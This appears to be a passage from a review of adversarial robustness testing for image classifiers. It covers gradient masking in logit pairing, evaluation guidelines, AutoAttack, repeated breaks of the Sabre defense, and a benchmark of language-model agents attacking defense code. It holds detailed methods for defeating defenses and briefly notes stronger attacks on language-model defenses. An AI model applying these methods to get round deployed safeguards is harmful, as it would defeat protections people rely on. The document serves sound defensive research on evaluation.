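For all four networks, a black-box attack lowered accuracy more than PGD with its usual settings, which is Athalye and colleagues' second warning sign. Anyone who had run such an attack in 2018 would have had reason to doubt the white-box figures. Even SPSA, an older attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the image, reduced the MNIST logit-squeezing network's accuracy to 54.1%, compared with 70.6% under the usual PGD and 5.0% under PGD with many restarts.

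### Masking that the network learned

Mosbach and colleagues call the effect "a particular case of masked or obfuscated gradients". It is certainly gradient masking. Whether it also counts as obfuscated gradients depends on how strictly one reads that term, which Athalye and colleagues use for masking that follows from the way a defense is built. A logit-pairing network has no rounding step, random choice or long chain of repeated passes, and the attacker can compute its gradients exactly. The distortion came from training, as in the MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues had studied, so "gradient masking" is the more precise name.

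BPDA broke thermometer encoding by replacing an operation that had no usable derivative. Logit pairing has no such operation, so an attacker can use ordinary PGD with more steps, larger steps and more starting points.

### Pairing added to adversarial training

Mosbach and colleagues criticized ALP less severely than its variants that need less computation. The table gives the accuracy of the networks they trained, with and without pairing, under their strongest attack. "Half" means that half of the training images were adversarial, as Kannan and colleagues recommended, and "all" means that all of them were. On Tiny ImageNet, both the adversarial training examples and the attacks in the table were targeted.

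| Dataset | Adversarial share of training images | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | All | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing helped on all three datasets when half the images were adversarial, but not reliably when all of them were. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the 0.2-point gain in the last row amounts to two images and could easily be due to chance. Clean accuracy also fell with that gain, from 41.2% to 37.0%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the larger gains were real robustness or masking that their strongest attack had failed to overcome.

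Their results only partly support Engstrom and colleagues' criticisms. ALP without labelled adversarial images, the form Engstrom and colleagues criticized, kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than adversarial training alone, but only 0.8% on the harder Tiny ImageNet.

The evidence on targeted training is also mixed. With half the Tiny ImageNet training images adversarial and no pairing, switching from targeted to untargeted examples raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 17.9%. With all of them adversarial, the same switch lowered it from 16.3% to 12.5%. Adding pairing to the untargeted version with half the images adversarial raised accuracy under attack to 20.1%, the highest in these tests, but lowered clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%.

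*Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) offers a possible reason for such losses. For a noticeable share of images, the pairing term carries too much weight and interferes with reducing the classification loss. In the earlier numerical example, too, the pairing term was several times larger than the classification losses.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet without pairing

Kannan and colleagues' comparison also depended on the 3.9% they had measured for adversarial training alone. In December 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues showed in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training could do far better on ImageNet. They trained only on adversarial images, made each with 30 PGD steps, and used 128 graphics processors. Their plain ResNet-101 kept 49.7% accuracy under a 10-step targeted attack with the same budget of 16/255, compared with the 27.9% reported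 for ALP.

The two teams used different networks and code, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pairing. Still, the 3.9% figure clearly understated what adversarial training could achieve, and it made ALP's improvement look more important than it was.

Xie and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 2,000 steps. The accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-152, fell from 52.5% at 10 steps to 39.2% at 2,000. Adding blocks that filter noise out of the network's internal features raised these figures to 55.7% and 42.6%. The attacks gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which suggests that PGD could find little more from its starting point. These tests were targeted too, so they are weaker evidence of robustness to untargeted attacks. Adversarial training also lowered the plain ResNet-152's clean accuracy to 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

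Xie and colleagues used the 27.9% figure as the previous best result but called ALP's robustness "subject to controversy". They cited the ALP paper as a NeurIPS 2018 paper, while Mosbach and colleagues, in a workshop paper at the same conference, cited it as a preprint. Neither team reported a new test of the unreleased models.

More recent ImageNet results mostly use a budget of 4/255, a quarter of ALP's, and count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, where the newest entry dates from 2024. The best ImageNet entry classified 62.12% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 78.80% of clean images. The best undefended network classified 91.0% of clean images correctly.

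In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related network, Swin-L, on 1,000 images. After adversarial training without logit pairing, its accuracy was 63.9% under 100-step PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. That drop of less than two points compares with a 28-point drop for the released ALP network when Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD for longer and repeated it.

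## How defenses should be tested, and whether testing has improved

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defenses in February 2019. The nine co-authors included people from both sides of the two disputes, with Goodfellow and Kurakin on one side and Athalye and Carlini on the other. They built their checklist from known failures. For each item, they knew of several published evaluations whose flaws it would have revealed.

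### The 2019 rules

A defense needs a threat model precise enough that an experiment could refute its claim of robustness. Without one, either nobody can refute the claim or anyone can do so trivially, by changing the image beyond recognition. Attackers have to stay within the threat model too. If a designer claims robustness to changes of length up to 1.5, an attack that uses longer changes may be useful research, but it doesn't break the defense. Kannan and colleagues tested logit pairing on ImageNet only against targeted attacks, and a precise threat model would have made clear how narrow their claim was.

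Designers should then try to break their own defense with an adaptive attack, which is built for that defense using knowledge of how it works. Researchers tuned existing attacks against earlier defenses, so those attacks may fail against a new defense even if it is not robust. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, and advise trying any new attack on models already known to be insecure. An adaptive attack as strong as BPDA would have exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding. Its designers had written a special attack for it, but they used the same attack for training and testing.

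The next rule is to tune the attack until more effort no longer improves it. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of steps until the curve flattens, then doubling the steps to check. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so there is little reason to stop early. Following this rule would have exposed the weakness of logit pairing, since going from 20 to 100 steps significantly lowered the released network's accuracy.

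The guidelines also say that using at least ten random starting points had worked well in earlier research. Ten would not have been enough for some of the logit-pairing networks that Mosbach and colleagues attacked.

Gradient-free and transfer attacks can show whether a defended network's gradients are misleading, since neither uses them. Carlini and colleagues recommend building transfer attacks on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defense. Gradient-free attacks can also miss weaknesses, and in 2019 they did poorly against randomized models. Transfer attacks revealed thermometer encoding's weakness in its designers' own tests, but the designers still reported the higher accuracy under white-box attack as its robustness.

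Testers should combine the results of different attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on half the images and another fools it on the other half, each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can use both reduces accuracy to zero.

Finally, designers should release their code and the exact models they tested. An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them. Releasing a different model is much less useful because its results may not match the published ones. Releasing the exact model would have settled the dispute over logit pairing, where the designers could reply that the network attackers had broken was not the one that produced their figures.

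Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a worthless defense could pass every item, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses of the time, failed some. Carlini and colleagues asked other researchers to keep re-testing published defenses even if every designer followed their advice. At the time, they counted about one paper re-evaluating earlier defenses for every ten proposing new ones.

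### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Designers changed how they tested their defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They also examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. All the designers had published their code or supplied it on request, and almost all had tried adaptive attacks.

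Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen, and most added no robustness. They contacted every team beforehand, and all but one replied, acknowledging that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues had picked defenses that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they had chosen the defenses before attacking them and reported every case.

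The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own defense. Others had given the attack the wrong goal, such as moving the network's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean image. The largest move may leave the label unchanged. Even a perfect search can therefore fail, so running the attack for longer doesn't help and a convergence test won't reveal the problem.

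Several teams had combined their defense with adversarial training and reported that the two together worked best. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training had been too weak. The same pattern had appeared with thermometer encoding.

### AutoAttack

Also in 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, which removes much of the tuning from a test. It runs two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than the designers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

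Testing with a variety of attacks matters. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) report that one defense's accuracy was 32.3% under its designers' PGD attack, 8.2% under a self-tuning version of PGD, and 0.7% under FAB.

AutoAttack makes it harder to publish a defense that fails when an attack runs for a few more steps or is replaced with another standard attack. But it runs the same attacks on every defense, so it can't replace an adaptive attack, and Croce and Hein called the two complementary. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they studied.

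Later results reviewed by Talluri support this. One newer attack was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. Defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, failed in 2025 once researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples. Even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. Defenses for language models have had the same problem. Talluri cites a stronger attack that raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

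### Warning signs as a pass mark

Designers began to treat the absence of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs as proof that a defense was sound, although the signs were never meant to catch every case of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that did this and test a defense that showed none of the five signs.

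The defense adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during training how much to add. Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with perturbations of up to 4/255, and trained every network adversarially. Under 10-step PGD, the network had 50.9% accuracy without the noise and 60.6% with it. They then averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the method that had already broken randomized defenses in 2018. The noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, more than 6 points below that of the network without noise.

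One counterexample is enough to show that the absence of the signs doesn't rule out masking. Even so, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, cited the absence of three of the signs as evidence that their defense doesn't rely on masking. They showed that accuracy falls with more attack steps and with a larger budget, and that white-box attacks do better than a black-box one. They also ran AutoAttack, but no attack designed for their defense.

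Their defense, A3, is a small module that scales down some signals inside a network. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In the middle row, the network has the module but passes signals through it unchanged.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| With A3, module switched off | 48.9% | 46.7% |
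| With A3, module switched on | 57.0% | 47.3% |

The module as a whole adds 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching it on at test time adds 8.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack. So its test-time effect seems to be mostly to hinder PGD, although training with it may bring a small real benefit. An obvious adaptive attack would build adversarial examples with the module switched off, then try them with it on.

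### Testing the attack

Most of these checks look for signs that an attack has gone wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues developed a more direct test, in which they plant an adversarial example and see whether the designers' attack can find it. For a single image, the test works like this:

1. Keep the defended network except for its last layer, so that whatever made it hard to attack remains in place.
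2. Draw 999 random points from inside the perturbation budget around the image, and one point from a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value has changed by the full budget.
3. Train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the corner point in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the designers' attack on the new network, starting from the clean image. The corner point is an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find it or another one.
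5. Try random guessing as well. If guessing often succeeds, the test is too easy to say much about the attack.

They repeated this for 512 CIFAR-10 images and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed, including the original evaluation of thermometer encoding. The defense's designers could have run such a test before publication without first inventing BPDA.

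The designers' attack on one defense that nobody had yet broken found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to an error in the evaluation code, which let part of the network change during the attack. After they fixed it and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. The corrected attack also reduced the accuracy of the original defense from 60.15% to 1% or less.

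Failing the test shows that a defense's evaluation can't be trusted, but it doesn't prove that the defense is weak. Flawed evaluations can also pass, and two did. One passed because the test was too easy for that network. In the other, the attack worked, but the designers had given it the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted test cannot catch this because the new network labels every image correctly before the attack.

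### Sabre

The checklist helps only if designers and reviewers use it. Sabre, a defense that filters noise from an image before classifying it, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. Its designers claimed that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code.

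Sabre's published results already contained clear signs that its evaluation was flawed. Its designers reported about 93% accuracy with a budget of 0.5, which allows an attacker to turn every image grey. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20-step PGD. The designers had run no gradient-free or adaptive attacks. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a picture of the results, and pointed it to the relevant parts, it identified both impossible figures.

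The error in the code was an unnecessary use of BPDA. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with a crude approximation, which weakened the attack. The designers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with another small change.

| Version of Sabre | Why the attack failed | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a useful gradient | Remove BPDA | 0% |
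| Second | A faulty rounding step reversed the gradient | Apply BPDA to the rounding | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while building the attack | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Step the opposite way | 4% |

Carlini trained the network used to test the second version, because the designers had not yet released theirs. On MNIST, that version rounded every pixel to black or white, and the attack succeeded on only 21% of images. But rounding without the rest of Sabre had done better in earlier work, with an attack success rate of 13%.

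In their reply, Sabre's designers said they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, as AutoAttack does. They said that designing an attack specifically for Sabre was outside the scope of their paper, and that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. On the impossible 93% at a budget of 0.5, the designers accepted that a change that defeats Sabre exists in theory, but said that no attack is guaranteed to find it. That is true, but it means the 93% was a result of the attack failing to find the change and isn't evidence that Sabre is robust.

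Sabre's designers also compared their defense with a weak baseline. They reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST, where Carlini puts the correct figure above 90%. They attributed the gap to training with 7 PGD steps instead of 40. The weak baseline made Sabre look like a larger advance than it was, as had happened with logit pairing on ImageNet.

### Language-model agents as testers

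Re-testing defenses takes expert time and brings little credit, since researchers rarely regard breaking a single defense as publishable. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether language-model agents could do the work. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if its attack cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unmodified images.

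AI agents were tested on 51 implementations of defenses from research papers, including thermometer encoding and logit pairing, and on 24 from a self-study course that Carlini and Kurakin wrote in 2020, with the code simplified for teaching. The best agent on the course exercises, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 (75%) but only 13% of the research implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 of 51 (about 21%), but broke only 13 of the 24 exercises.

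The agents worked in four stages: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend it to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they got 31 of the 51 research implementations through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. Most failures came in the first two stages, before the agents had tried an attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacked. None produced a working attack on the logit-pairing implementation either, although Engstrom and colleagues had broken that defense in 2018 with little more than extra PGD steps.

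These scores, which Talluri was still citing in April 2026, come from models available in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. If newer agents can handle old research code, routine re-testing could become cheap. Even in 2025, an attempt cost about $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

For the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues also selected 211 papers with public code and tried to run it. After a few hours' work on each paper, they could run the code from only 46, mostly because the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions.

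### Goodfellow's case for changing models

In March 2019, a month after the guidelines appeared, Goodfellow (2019) argued in *A Research Agenda* that researchers were also neglecting what he calls correlated attacks, in which a real attacker finds a single mistake and uses it repeatedly. A standard test instead attacks each image once and reports the average. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of images right even under the best possible attack. An attacker who finds one image from the other 1% can keep submitting it, and if the classifier doesn't change, it will be wrong every time.

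Goodfellow therefore called any fixed model, including one with built-in randomness, a "sitting duck", and proposed models that keep changing how they classify while in use. These models would probably need other protections too, such as rejecting uncertain inputs, learning from newly labelled examples and limiting access to them. Goodfellow offered this as a direction for research, not a complete solution.

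Thermometer encoding and logit pairing both produce fixed models, so by this argument they would have been inadequate against a persistent attacker even if their published figures had been right. A changing model would be harder to test, because the tester would have to track the attacker's success over time. The test would also have to let the attacker know how the model changes, or the defense would depend on secrecy. The nearest evidence so far is discouraging. Carlini, Rando and colleagues note that in 2022 Croce and colleagues broke nine defenses that adapt at test time. But those defenses adjust to each input, while Goodfellow proposed models that change throughout their use.
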